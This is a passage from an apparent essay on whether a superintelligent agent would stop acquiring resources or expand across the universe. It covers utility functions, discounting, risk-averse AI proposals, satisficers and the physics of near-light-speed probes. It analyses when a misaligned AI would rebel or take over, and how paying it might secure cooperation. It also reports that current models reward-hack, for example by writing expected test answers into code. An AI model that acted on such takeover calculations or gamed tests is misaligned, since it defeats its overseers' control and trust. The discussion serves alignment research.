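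A designer could also add a small penalty for expansion. If the agent loses a billionth of a unit of utility for every star it takes, it will leave the second star alone once checks at home have reduced the chance of a fault below one in a billion. A limited target therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop, but adding a tiny penalty can be enough to stop it. The exact wording of the goal also matters a lot. An agent that wants 32 paperclips to exist for as long as possible has an unending task, since it must guard them against asteroids and eventually the death of the Sun.

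In an online discussion of open-ended goals, jemal young objects that the idea of an agent maximising its certainty has no empirical basis so far, and that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine". This is true of present systems, but they have little opportunity to gather resources for further checks. Their stopping is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it could run another thousand checks with almost no effort.

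### What happens to the surplus

Real agents may have many goals, and one insatiable goal among them may be enough. Suppose an agent owns a galaxy and has two goals. The first is the satiable one above, with a weight of 0.999. The second has a weight of only 0.001, but its satisfaction rises in proportion to the share of the galaxy devoted to it. The agent does best by giving resources to the first goal until another system would add more to the second:

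0.999 × e^(−R₁) = 0.001/10¹¹, so R₁ ≈ 32.

The first goal gets 32 solar systems and the second gets the other 99,999,999,968. An observer who saw only how the agent spent its resources would conclude that it cared almost entirely about the second goal, even though that goal has a weight of 0.001.

Alex Mallen makes a similar point about AI systems in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in March 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He argues that developers should consider satisfying unintended preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as a desire for a high score on a piece of work. But he warns that if 90% of a system's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious and harmful, satisfying the 90% leaves the system acting almost entirely on the other 10%. He compares this to a hostile population that has more time to organise a rebellion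 once it no longer has to struggle for food.

The argument becomes more troubling as the number of goals grows. If each of 50 goals had an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, there would be a 92% chance that at least one was. This figure is only an illustration, because goals produced by the same training process are unlikely to be independent.

A satisfied goal can still make an agent cautious. Mallen notes that the system's motivations that take few resources to satisfy would still give it a strong reason not to get caught. In the example with two goals, an agent that already owns 40 systems has a utility of about 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. Like Tarsney's agent with the same prospects, it would accept almost no risk of losing what it has. The surplus argument predicts how such an agent would use resources it can get safely, but it doesn't show that the agent would take large risks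 to get more.

This caution depends on the second goal being worth at most 0.001 in total. If each additional system added 0.001 without limit, a galaxy would be worth 100 million units of utility, and the agent would risk everything for a chance of about one in 100 million of gaining it. The argument also assumes that the agent adds its goals together and that none of them counts against expansion. An agent that judges each outcome by whichever goal is least satisfied, or that wants most of the universe left alone, needn't behave this way.

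### When gains arrive late

An agent may also stop because the next gain is too far in the future. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts future resources exponentially. Since it can't expand faster than light, its territory grows much more slowly than exponentially. By his estimate, the resources it gains each year grow roughly as the square of the elapsed time while it spreads through evenly distributed matter, but only in proportion to that time while it fills the flat disc of the Milky Way. One might therefore expect a date after which expansion is no longer worthwhile for the agent.

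Bostrom replies that discounting shrinks the present value of the resources an agent will spend as well as those it will gain. Both a probe launched in 100 million years and the resources it would win are worth almost nothing today. If launching the probe will be worthwhile then, discounting between now and then gives the agent no reason to plan otherwise.

He adds that the two shrink together up to a constant factor, and for a probe this factor depends on travel time. The agent spends resources at launch and gains only after the probe has arrived and built something. If that takes T years and the discount rate is δ, the gain keeps e^(−δT) of its value relative to the resources spent. At 1% a year, a gain 200 years after launch keeps 13.5% of its value. A gain 2.5 million years after launch, about the time light takes to reach the Andromeda galaxy, keeps a fraction e^(−25,000).

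No prize is large enough to compensate for that. If a successful probe brings in M times what it cost, the agent launches only if M × e^(−δT) is greater than 1, which means that

T < ln(M)/δ.

Suppose an agent could gain all the stars of a galaxy, about 2 × 10⁴¹ kilograms of matter, by sending a one-kilogram probe, not counting fuel. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the agent would wait at most 9,500 years for that return. The flight to Andromeda would be worthwhile only if the agent's discount rate were below about 0.004% a year.

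Short trips can be worthwhile even to an agent that discounts the future steeply. A probe that travels ten light years at a tenth of light speed arrives after 100 years and might spend another 100 building. At a discount rate of 10% a year, gaining a single solar system would justify sending a one-kilogram probe and waiting almost 700 years. Each new settlement would then face the same decision and make the same choice. In 10,000 hops, over two million years, the agent could cross the whole Milky Way, although it would never have chosen a direct flight of that length. It would probably stop near the edge of the galaxy, because there are few stars beyond it to use as stepping stones. The Large Magellanic Cloud, a small companion galaxy, is about 160,000 light years away. Even at light speed and a discount rate of only 1% a year, a gain there would keep just e^(−1,600) of its value.

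So Bostrom is right that discounting needn't end expansion, but at ordinary rates it would probably confine an agent to its own galaxy. Expanding in hops is also worthwhile only if the agent values what its settlements do where they are. If it wants the digits of pi delivered to Earth, each hop outward adds to the delay, and expansion ends much closer to Earth. An agent that doesn't discount at all faces none of these limits, and may save its energy until the universe is colder.

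A superintelligence's discount rate is hard to guess. Developers often use a discount factor in training, but it applies to steps in a task rather than to years, and the trained system needn't discount the future in the same way.

### Agents that dislike gambles

Some researchers want to give AI systems a satiable attitude to resources on purpose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training them to be risk-averse, so that they would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Their model is the function used above. With wealth *w* in dollars, their main example is

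u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*),

so R₀ is $100 instead of a solar system.

The aim is to make it affordable to pay a misaligned AI, one with goals that its developers didn't intend, to cooperate. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and gets nothing if it fails. If its utility is proportional to resources, it will demand more than half the universe to cooperate. With the risk-averse utility, taking over is worth at most 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. Even if the AI is only 51% confident that humans will keep their promise, an offer of $394 is enough, because 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) is slightly more than 0.5.

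The deal can work across a wide range of values for R₀. If R₀ is $1 million, the AI is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and the necessary offer is $3.94 million. But if R₀ is too small, the AI is so risk-averse that it would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than work honestly for a 51% chance of $394.

These agents still prefer more resources to fewer. Thornley and MacAskill think it would probably be better if AI systems didn't care about resources at all. They expect that to be difficult because many training tasks require systems to acquire resources, so they propose shaping the drive instead of removing it.

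Whether an agent of this kind would expand depends on how the cost of a probe compares with R₀. If a probe costs *c* and its success would bring in an enormous amount, the agent launches it only if the chance of failure is below e^(−*c*/R₀). When R₀ is a solar system and building the probe takes a thousandth of one, almost any chance of success is enough. When R₀ is $100 and the probe costs $1 billion, the chance of failure has to be below e^(−10,000,000), so the agent would not launch it. Becoming richer would not change this, because with this function an agent's willingness to gamble doesn't depend on its wealth.

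Expansion consists of a very large number of gambles, so the exact form of risk aversion matters. Under many forms, an agent that refuses to launch one probe may agree to launch ten thousand, because the successes and failures average out. Thornley and MacAskill point out that their function avoids this, since an agent that would refuse each of a set of independent gambles on its own also refuses the whole set.

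The proposal is weakest for superintelligent systems. Forethought accepts that an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning would rebel, since it couldn't be equally certain of getting paid. The hope is to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal that they are misaligned or help to align their successors. Even a risk-averse superintelligence that had already taken over could have a reason to spread. If one disaster could destroy everything it had around one star, copies around several others would be insurance.

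Thornley and MacAskill also consider whether an AI might take over to prevent a catastrophe. They add a separate 20% risk of disaster to the case above. A successful takeover would prevent the disaster completely, whereas payment would only let the AI soften it. The AI faces a 10% chance of the full disaster if it rebels. If it cooperates, it faces a 9.8% chance of the full disaster and a 10.2% chance of a softened one. With this utility function, the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate, because it thinks the humans are slightly more likely to pay than it is to win. A very powerful AI is therefore still a problem, since it would rate its chances of winning higher.

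Researchers have begun to test whether such training works. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote lists of first-person statements describing a risk-averse character, including the utility function with R₀ at $100. They then trained each of four open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Google's Gemma family, to imitate a copy of itself that had the list in its instructions. The training questions were open-ended, but the test offered explicit gambles. In one, the model imagines it has $70,000 and chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, losing everything if the gamble fails. The intended answer is the first gamble, because it has the lower chance of ruin.

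On reworked versions of the test, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models gave the intended answer 90% and 95% of the time, against 46–57% for models trained on the test's original format. But with Gemma, the models trained on the original format did as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference. All four models also became more inclined toward quick rewards, which suggests that training for one limit on ambition may unintentionally strengthen another.

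Dhoot and colleagues also describe earlier work by Kristina Zhang and colleagues, in which risk aversion learned from small sums partly carried over to astronomically large ones, though even those were hypothetical. Developers can't train a system on real opportunities to take over the world, so, as *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize* explains, they have to train in controlled settings and hope that the behaviour survives outside them.

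### Settling for a good enough plan

Another suggestion is to build satisficers, agents that accept any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level instead of looking for the best plan. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes one that has a target of nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, the expected number is nine, so it has no reason to recount them.

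Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may be as dangerous as a maximiser. A maximiser with the same utility function would do at least as well in expectation as any plan that reaches the satisficer's target, so the easiest way to reach the target may be to become a maximiser and plan as one. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which the satisficer must do this to reach its target. Sally, a satisficer on a game show, has a target of nine paperclips in expectation. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which raises it to exactly nine, so she rewrites herself before the toss.

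Other commenters objected that a satisficer already at its target has no reason to change, and that Armstrong should have put the limit on utility rather than on the expected number of clips. His satisficer would accept a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ clips, because the expected number is ten. If utility stops rising at nine clips, the agent rejects that gamble and makes nine clips. Armstrong replied that such an agent is a maximiser with bounded utility. It can count its clips obsessively, so it has the same problem as Bostrom's agent.

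A satisficer could also leave its own code alone and build a separate maximiser, or a self-replicating machine that keeps making paperclips after the target has been met. How likely this is depends on the task. A superintelligence that wants nine paperclips can bend some wire, which is simpler than designing a new mind. If it wants to cure a difficult disease, handing the problem to a maximiser may be the easiest plan that is good enough. The definition of a satisficer allows this because it doesn't specify which acceptable plan the agent will pick.

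A quantiliser has a more definite rule. It ranks a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, by expected utility and picks one at random from, say, the best 1%. If only one in a million of the ordinary actions would start unlimited expansion, the quantiliser has at most a one in 10,000 chance of picking one, even if such actions rank highest and a maximiser would always pick one.

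This protection weakens with repetition. Over 10,000 independent decisions at that maximum risk, the chance of at least one such action rises to 63%, and a single self-replicating probe may be enough to start the process. The protection also depends on the starting distribution. If it contains every plan that a superintelligence could devise, plans to gather vast resources may make up much of the best 1%. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who co-wrote the risk-aversion proposal says that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

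Some writers argue that training will eventually turn any capable agent into an expected-utility maximiser, because other agents can fall into sequences of choices that leave them certain to lose. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument. Even if it is right, the agent could still reach a point where it has enough, because an expected-utility maximiser can have a satiable goal.

### Which kind of goal training might produce

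*What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (2026), an online post, suggests three possibilities. Developers might train a capable system on tasks with no end. They might reward it for a running total, without a final reward or a penalty for taking longer, as in a boat-racing game where the player can keep collecting points without finishing the race. Or a system might acquire an open-ended goal internally because pursuing that goal happens to work well on limited tasks, though the post describes this as very unlikely.

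Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives evidence for a different kind of goal. It reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into their code, and that this behaviour increasingly resembles a desire to do well in training and evaluation. Mallen thinks such a desire could take few resources to satisfy, since a system that wants a high score for its answer is satisfied once someone assigns that score. But he doesn't expect this to hold back a system vastly more powerful than humanity. Suppose the system values what it already gets at 99% of the best it could hope for, and is 95% confident that developers will keep providing it. It would then expect to gain from a takeover if its chance of success were above 94%. After the takeover, it would be like Bostrom's agent, with its score secure except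 for remote dangers that more resources might reduce.

Finding out what a system wants is also difficult. When Mallen offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of rewards, it mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, which he then made. He doesn't know how much to trust these answers.

A trained system may not have a single, well-defined goal. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes training as selecting motivations, which can be as narrow as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one. A system can have many of these without any coherent long-term goal. This describes current systems better than the idea of a paperclip maximiser does. It also makes the surplus argument more relevant, because a system with hundreds of separate motivations is more likely to have one that can never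 be satisfied.

Whether a superintelligence would ever have enough may depend partly on its developers. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists as its first hypothesis that a system will have the goals people write down for it, either in a general specification or in direct instructions. If training succeeds in making a superintelligence follow instructions, the same system could have a satiable goal one day and an insatiable one the next. For example, if told to cure a particular disease, it would have little to do afterward except check that the disease was gone, but if told to do as much science as possible, it would have a use for every star it could reach.

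## Why arriving sooner matters, and how close to light speed is worth going

An agent that has a use for every star it can reach must still decide when to set out and how fast to travel. One reason to hurry would be a rival who might get there first. Even without rivals, the agent has reason to hurry, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, and the expansion of space carries more galaxies out of reach every year.

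### What a year of delay loses

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian who counts every worthwhile life the stars could support, each second of delay in colonising space wastes an enormous number of possible lives. But he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, such a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years in return for a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that permanently rules out colonisation.

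The argument applies equally to an agent that values digits of pi instead of lives. In February 2019, Diffractor extended it to any agent whose first priority is colonising space, in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong called *So You Want To Colonize The Universe*. The series described travelling as close as possible to light speed as a very strong convergent instrumental goal. An agent that reaches a galaxy a year earlier gains a year of its starlight. Ord puts the Milky Way's output at 4 × 10³⁷ watts and humanity's power use at about 1.2 × 10¹³ watts, so one year of the galaxy's light would last humanity 3 × 10²⁴ years at today's rate.

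The loss is a tiny share of what the agent could have, though. The radius of the reachable universe shrinks by about one light year per year. Ord calculates that its volume therefore shrinks by one part in 5 billion each year, or about three galaxies.

By his figures, an agent that waits a million years loses only about 0.02% of the galaxies it could have reached. The loss at first grows roughly in proportion to the delay, reaching about 2% after 100 million years. It is about a fifth after a billion years and about four fifths after ten billion. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own group remain reachable, out of the original 20 billion.

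For an agent choosing between plans, the share of resources lost to delay usually matters most. If a year of preparation raises the chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion, an agent whose utility is proportional to its resources should spend the year preparing. Ord says the same of a year that improves the spacecraft's speed, or what the civilisation does in each galaxy, by that proportion.

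How much the wasted starlight adds to this loss depends on the agent's technology. The Milky Way's light carries away about 1.4 × 10²⁸ kilograms of mass a year, or one part in 14 trillion of the mass of its stars. An agent that can turn matter directly into energy therefore loses about 3,000 times more from the expansion of space than from burning stars. The waste matters more to an agent that can use only starlight. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that a typical star radiates about 0.07% of its mass over its life. At the present rate, a year's light is about one ten-billionth of the stars' lifetime output, which is half the share that the agent loses to expansion each year.

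Neither loss gives an agent much reason to rush. An agent that cares only about its own galaxy has even less, because gravity will keep the Milky Way and its neighbours together. Danger at home could be a much stronger reason to leave. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that something destroys the agent's only solar system, the expected loss from a year's delay is 5,000 times greater from that risk than from departing galaxies. This is a reason to settle a few other stars soon, but it doesn't require probes that travel near light speed.

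### A launch from one solar system

Whether more speed is worthwhile depends on what a launch involves. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out a scheme for sending self-replicating probes from the Solar System to every galaxy within range. They wanted to show that such a project is possible and don't claim that anyone will carry it out this way. They assume that humans can eventually do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can do any task that humans can do. A one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns, so the first assumption implies that humans could eventually build small machines that copy themselves.

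The scheme begins on Mercury, where machines build one square kilometre of solar panels. They use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into orbit, where factories turn it into more solar collectors. These collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate satellites that capture the Sun's light, and they beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector. On these figures, the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the planet removed in the last four. The exact assumptions make little difference, because the power supply grows exponentially once the first collectors are working.

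Rockets are a wasteful way to reach high speeds because they have to accelerate their own fuel. The scheme instead uses fixed launchers, such as lasers, or coilguns that push the probe with magnetic fields. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that at least half of the energy the launcher uses ends up in the probe.

Each probe carries a replicator, which copies itself. "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that the replicator has a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Its blueprints would take up little of that mass, since DNA can hold about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. As an upper limit, the paper uses 500 tonnes, the mass of a replicator that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very cautious assumptions.

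The launcher can't help the probe stop at its destination, so Armstrong and Sandberg give most probes a rocket for braking, powered by nuclear fission, nuclear fusion or antimatter. A probe without a rocket can let the expansion of space slow it down, but this works only for very distant galaxies and takes far longer. Their plan also includes spare probes, because some will hit dust.

| Braking | Launch speed | Launch mass | Galaxies targeted | Probes per galaxy | Sunlight needed |
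|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None | 0.99*c* | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The last column shows how long the launch would use the swarm's entire power output. With 500-tonne replicators, the times rise to between 754 and 11,400 years. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

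On arrival, a replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself and builds another Dyson swarm. It then sends probes to the other stars in its galaxy. The first probes fly to their target galaxies without stopping at stars on the way, so two or three generations of replicators are enough to reach almost every star.

The table also shows that the faster option can take less energy. Antimatter probes travel faster than fusion probes, but launching them all takes less than half as much sunlight, because the better rocket makes each probe 3,000 times lighter. Travelling at 0.99*c* would be impractical for an agent with only fusion rockets, because it would have to launch more than a billion tonnes to stop a 30-gram replicator from that speed. With fission rockets, the probe would have to be heavier than Jupiter.

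Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the scheme. If space contained ten times as many large dust grains, they say, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda. Their fission rocket must also extract 90% of the theoretical energy of its fuel. On the other hand, they don't rely on magnetic sails, which would brake against the magnetic field of the target galaxy and might need much less mass.

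### What more speed gains

A faster launch brings more distant galaxies within reach, and the volume within reach grows with the cube of distance. In the next table, the mass figures for the first three speeds are from Sandberg and colleagues, and the others follow from the same physics. The fourth column shows the energy needed to launch one 30-gram replicator with its antimatter rocket, expressed as the mass the agent would have to convert completely into energy.

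| Launch speed | Energy per kg launched, in units of *mc*² | Launch mass | Energy per replicator | Mass within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 0.15 | 0.08 kg | 0.012 kg | 6.3 × 10⁵⁰ kg |
| 0.8*c* | 0.67 | 0.21 kg | 0.14 kg | 4.2 × 10⁵¹ kg |
| 0.99*c* | 6.1 | 3.2 kg | 19 kg | 2.3 × 10⁵² kg |
| 0.999*c* | 21.4 | 24 kg | 520 kg | about 3 × 10⁵² kg |
| *c* (limit) | infinite | infinite | infinite | 3.5 × 10⁵² kg |

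Going from 0.5*c* to 0.8*c* multiplies the reachable mass by 6.6, and going on to 0.99*c* multiplies it by another 5.4. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) puts the furthest distance that anything can reach at 4.71 billion parsecs (15.4 billion light years, slightly less than Ord's figure), against 4.09 billion parsecs for a launch at 0.99*c*, so launching even faster would increase the reachable volume by at most a factor of about 1.5.

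As probes approach light speed, the energy they need rises faster than the mass they can reach. Launching at 0.99*c* takes nine times as much energy per kilogram as launching at 0.8*c*. It takes 140 times as much per replicator, because a faster probe also needs a bigger rocket to stop. Going from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c* multiplies the energy per replicator by another 27, but puts only about a third more mass within reach.

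Even so, the energy needed would not deter an agent with proportional utility from going at 0.99*c*. Launching 40 antimatter probes to each of 4.13 billion galaxies would take the energy from converting about 3 × 10¹² kilograms of matter. Compared with a launch at 0.8*c*, the agent would gain over 10³⁹ kilograms for every kilogram it uses. About 99% of the gain is dark matter and thin gas between the galaxies, which the agent may never be able to use, but the stars alone would supply many times the energy used for the launch. The probability that the probes arrive matters much more than the energy they need.

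Suppose an agent starts with one solar system and can send only one fleet. A fleet travelling at 0.8*c* is sure to succeed. A fleet travelling at 0.99*c* would reach 5.4 times as many stars, but it either succeeds or fails as a whole. If the agent's utility is proportional to the number of stars it has, it picks the faster fleet when the chance of success is above about 19%. If its utility is logarithmic in that number, the chance must be more than 96%, because the extra stars would add little to the utility it would get from the slower fleet. An agent that needs only a few dozen solar systems to meet its goal has no reason to send either fleet.

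These distances are for a probe that accelerates only once. As space expands, a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes, so its range depends heavily on the initial launch. A probe that stops along the way to gather energy and launch again can go much further. Sandberg reports that stopping every billion years extends the range at 0.5*c* from 1.24 to 2.31 billion parsecs. With very frequent stops, range becomes nearly proportional to launch speed, so a probe launched at half the speed of light gets nearly half as far as light.

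Relaunching greatly weakens the case for extreme speed. Agents that keep up their speed by relaunching can reach about 51% of the maximum volume at 0.8*c* and 97% at 0.99*c*. Going from 0.8*c* to 0.99*c* therefore multiplies the reachable volume by 1.9, compared with 5.4 without relaunching. Going faster than 0.99*c* would still let an agent arrive earlier, but would add only 3% to the volume it could reach.

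### Speed against numbers

An agent that wants to send as many probes as possible also has to decide how to split its resources between building probes and accelerating them. Suppose it has a total mass R, makes a fraction *f* of it into probes, and turns the rest into energy without any losses. The probes then have a mass of *f*R, and the energy available to launch them is (1 − *f*)R*c*². Setting this equal to their kinetic energy gives

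(γ − 1)*f*R*c*² = (1 − *f*)R*c*², so γ = 1/*f*.

Since *v* = *c*√(1 − 1/γ²), Sandberg obtains

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²).

An agent that turns 60% of its mass into probes can launch them at 0.8*c*. To reach 0.99*c* it can use only 14% for probes, and to reach 0.999*c* only 4.5%, so going from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c* cuts the number of probes by more than two-thirds. The agent would reach the highest possible speed by using all its mass to build and launch a single probe.

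This limit wouldn't constrain an agent following Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, because all 165 billion antimatter probes together have a mass of less than a billion tonnes, a few trillionths of the mass of Mercury. Sandberg concludes that, even at the highest feasible speeds, powering the expansion takes very few resources compared with those the agent can reach. The formula would matter more in a race between groups that put everything they have into arriving first.

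The agent needn't launch every probe at the same speed either. If it wants the last probe to arrive as early as possible, it should send slower probes to nearer galaxies so that they all arrive at the same time. Energy used to reach a nearby galaxy sooner would be better used to speed up a probe with further to go.

### Braking, dust and heat

The mass of the braking rocket follows from the relativistic rocket equation. If *u* is the effective speed of the exhaust, the smallest ratio of launch mass to payload is

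e^((*c*/*u*) × artanh(*v*/*c*)).

The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, grows without limit as *v* approaches *c*. A perfect rocket, which emits only light (*u* = *c*), would need a launch mass of 3 times its payload at 0.8*c*, 14 times at 0.99*c* and 45 times at 0.999*c*. Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter rocket, with an effective exhaust speed of 0.567*c*, would need 7, 107 and 814 times its payload at the same speeds. A better brake would therefore greatly help an agent that wants to go faster. The expansion of space slows a craft without extra mass, but Ord notes that relying on it can cut the reachable distance by as much as half.

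Dust may set a stricter limit. The energy of a collision grows in proportion to γ − 1, so a faster probe can survive only smaller grains, and smaller grains are more common. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that an unshielded probe can survive the energy of a grenade, about 800 kilojoules. At 0.99*c*, a grain about a hundredth of a millimetre across carries that much. If a probe has cross-section A and travels a distance *d* through space containing ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume, the agent must launch about

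e^(*d*Aρ)

probes for one to arrive. They assume the probe folds up to a cross-section of one square centimetre, which gives 31 probes for the furthest galaxies, and they round this up to 40.

The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the number of dangerous grains each is expected to meet, so an unshielded probe reaches a fairly sudden limit on its useful speed. The same calculation gives about 45,000 probes for each of the furthest galaxies at 0.999*c*, and about ten trillion at 0.9999*c*. Sending that many to every galaxy would take roughly six years of the Sun's energy output in the first case and 30 billion years of it in the second. At 0.99999*c* the number is about 10³⁴, and launching them to a single distant galaxy would take the mass-energy of billions of suns. Going faster than 0.9999*c* would also gain very little, since a probe launched at that speed can already reach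 over 95% of the volume that light can.

These figures depend on a rough model of dust between galaxies that no spacecraft has tested directly. The model probably overstates the danger in one way, because probes slow down as space expands. Sandberg finds the same general pattern with a different failure model, in which the risk rises with a power of γ. Below a certain speed the agent needs few spare probes, and above it the number needed grows without limit, but estimating that speed would require a specific design.

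A heavier probe can carry more shielding. Sandberg takes the energy that would break every chemical bond in the probe as an upper limit on what it can survive. For diamond, this is 66 megajoules per kilogram. If the most dangerous grain on the route is about a tenth of a millimetre across, the maximum speed is about 0.967*c* for a 10-kilogram probe and 0.9995*c* for a 100-kilogram one. In principle, an agent could keep adding mass to go faster, although a real impact would concentrate its damage in part of the probe.

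Gas then becomes a problem. The thin hydrogen between the stars hits a probe at γ = 2, or 0.87*c*, as a beam of fast protons carrying 46,000 watts per square metre, more than 30 times the intensity of sunlight above the Earth's atmosphere. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12, or about 0.997*c*. A long, thin probe with a one-square-centimetre front could go up to γ = 96. The protons also create showers of particles inside the probe, which could damage its electronics or its replicator. Gas is much thinner between galaxies, so the danger is greatest near the start and end of the journey, and Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching from staging points outside the Milky Way.

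Premise 3, that speed is worth what it takes to achieve, is therefore plausible up to about 0.99*c* for an agent with an open-ended goal and a good enough way to brake. Above that speed, the premise depends increasingly on shielding and on whether the agent can relaunch along the way. A superintelligence may well find better materials or a way to clear dust from its path, but it still can't reach more than light could.

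### How long to prepare

If better probes are worth having, the agent may do better to wait for them. Suppose it can launch now at speed *v*₁ or spend *d* years on research and then launch at a higher speed *v*₂. For a target L light years away, with speeds as fractions of *c* and ignoring the expansion of space, the later probe arrives first if

*d* < L(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂).

Over a billion light years, a probe takes 1,010.1 million years at 0.99*c* and 1,001.0 million at 0.999*c*. The faster probe arrives first even if the agent launches it 9 million years later. Raising the speed from 0.5*c* to 0.8*c* would justify a delay of up to 750 million years. Sandberg notes that at this distance it is worth waiting a year to gain a billionth of the speed of light.

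An agent that cares only about how much it eventually holds should be willing to wait even longer. If its probes maintain their speed, raising that speed from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c* enlarges the reachable volume by 2.7%. At the rate Ord gives, the agent would have to delay more than 130 million years to lose that much.

In a blog post that stevebowers (2013) quoted on a discussion forum, Armstrong advised colonisers to take their time and do research, but to go "very, very fast" when they set out. Stevebowers pointed out that a faster second wave would probably overtake the first, and that this could happen repeatedly until the colonisers reached a limit on speed.

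An early launch can be worthwhile even if later probes overtake it. A launch takes so little energy that the agent could send slow probes now and faster ones later. The slow probes would be insurance, since research might fail to produce a better probe or the agent might not survive to launch it. Under the delay rule, launching early is a mistake only if the agent gives up a substantially better probe to leave a little sooner.

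The rule also gives little reason to delay short trips. Travelling to the nearest star, about four light years away, at 0.999*c* instead of 0.99*c* saves two weeks. An agent following the rule might therefore settle nearby stars almost at once and spend a very long time preparing for trips to distant galaxies. The nearby settlements could supply energy and laboratories for that research.

The agent should wait at most millions of years for such an improvement, but a superintelligence might complete the research in only decades. Once it reaches technological maturity, it has almost nothing left to learn about propulsion, so it no longer has this reason to wait. It could then launch at the best speed available, unless it had other reasons to stay at home.

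### If dark energy is changing

All the figures for lost galaxies assume that dark energy keeps a constant density. The DESI galaxy survey has found hints that the density changes, but they are still too weak to count as a discovery. If it does change, and *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, settles permanently at −0.9 instead of −1, the reachable radius rises from 16.5 to about 19.5 billion light years, with the other cosmological measurements unchanged. The agent can then reach about 64% more galaxies.

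This would give the agent more to gain from expanding, but only slightly less reason to hurry. The radius would still shrink by one light year per year at present, because light that left a year earlier would already have travelled that far. The share of the volume lost each year would fall from one part in 5.5 billion to one part in 6.5 billion.

A bigger change could remove the deadline. If *w* settled between −1/3 and 0, the expansion would stop accelerating, and an agent that kept relaunching its probes could eventually reach any galaxy, however slowly they travelled. Faster probes would still arrive sooner and save more starlight, but an agent that doesn't discount the future and can convert matter into energy would have very little reason to approach light speed.

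If dark energy grew denser instead, the agent would have more reason to hurry. With *w* fixed at −1.1, the reachable radius would be about 14.3 billion light years, and the expansion would tear galaxies apart in a little over 100 billion years. If the universe eventually collapsed, the agent would also face a deadline and could lose any energy it had stored for the distant future.

DESI can't determine which of these futures will happen, because it measures how space expanded in the past, while the reachable radius depends on the next 100 billion years or so. An agent planning an intergalactic launch would therefore have good reason to study dark energy first. If dark energy's density turns out to be constant, the agent would lose about a millionth of the galaxies within its reach by spending 5,000 years on measurements.

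## Competition and expansion without a motive

An agent with no rivals nearby could spend 5,000 years measuring dark energy before launching anything, but an agent with a close rival might not risk the delay. Rivals can produce expansion in two ways. First, an agent that would rather stay at home may expand because it fears what others will do with the space it leaves empty. Second, even if no agent changes its plans, the contented ones stay where they are and the few that like to travel end up owning everything else.

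The second process needs very few expansionists. Suppose a thousand star systems have colonies, and 999 of them are content to stay where they are. The other sends out probes that start new colonies, which inherit the habit of expanding. Every system settled from then on belongs to descendants of that expansionist colony. A visitor a million years later would find expansionists nearly everywhere, although only one in a thousand of the original colonies wanted to expand.

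### How a frontier selects its settlers

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what this selection effect would favour. In his model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star system, and starts a colony. The colony grows for *s* years and then puts what it has gathered into new seeds. Each seed flies *x* light years at speed *v*, and many die on the way from dust, radiation or internal faults. If *s* includes the time a seed needs to stop, one generation takes *T* = *s* + *x*/*v* years. The expected number of seeds that survive the flight is

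G = R(*s*) / (C × A(*x*)),

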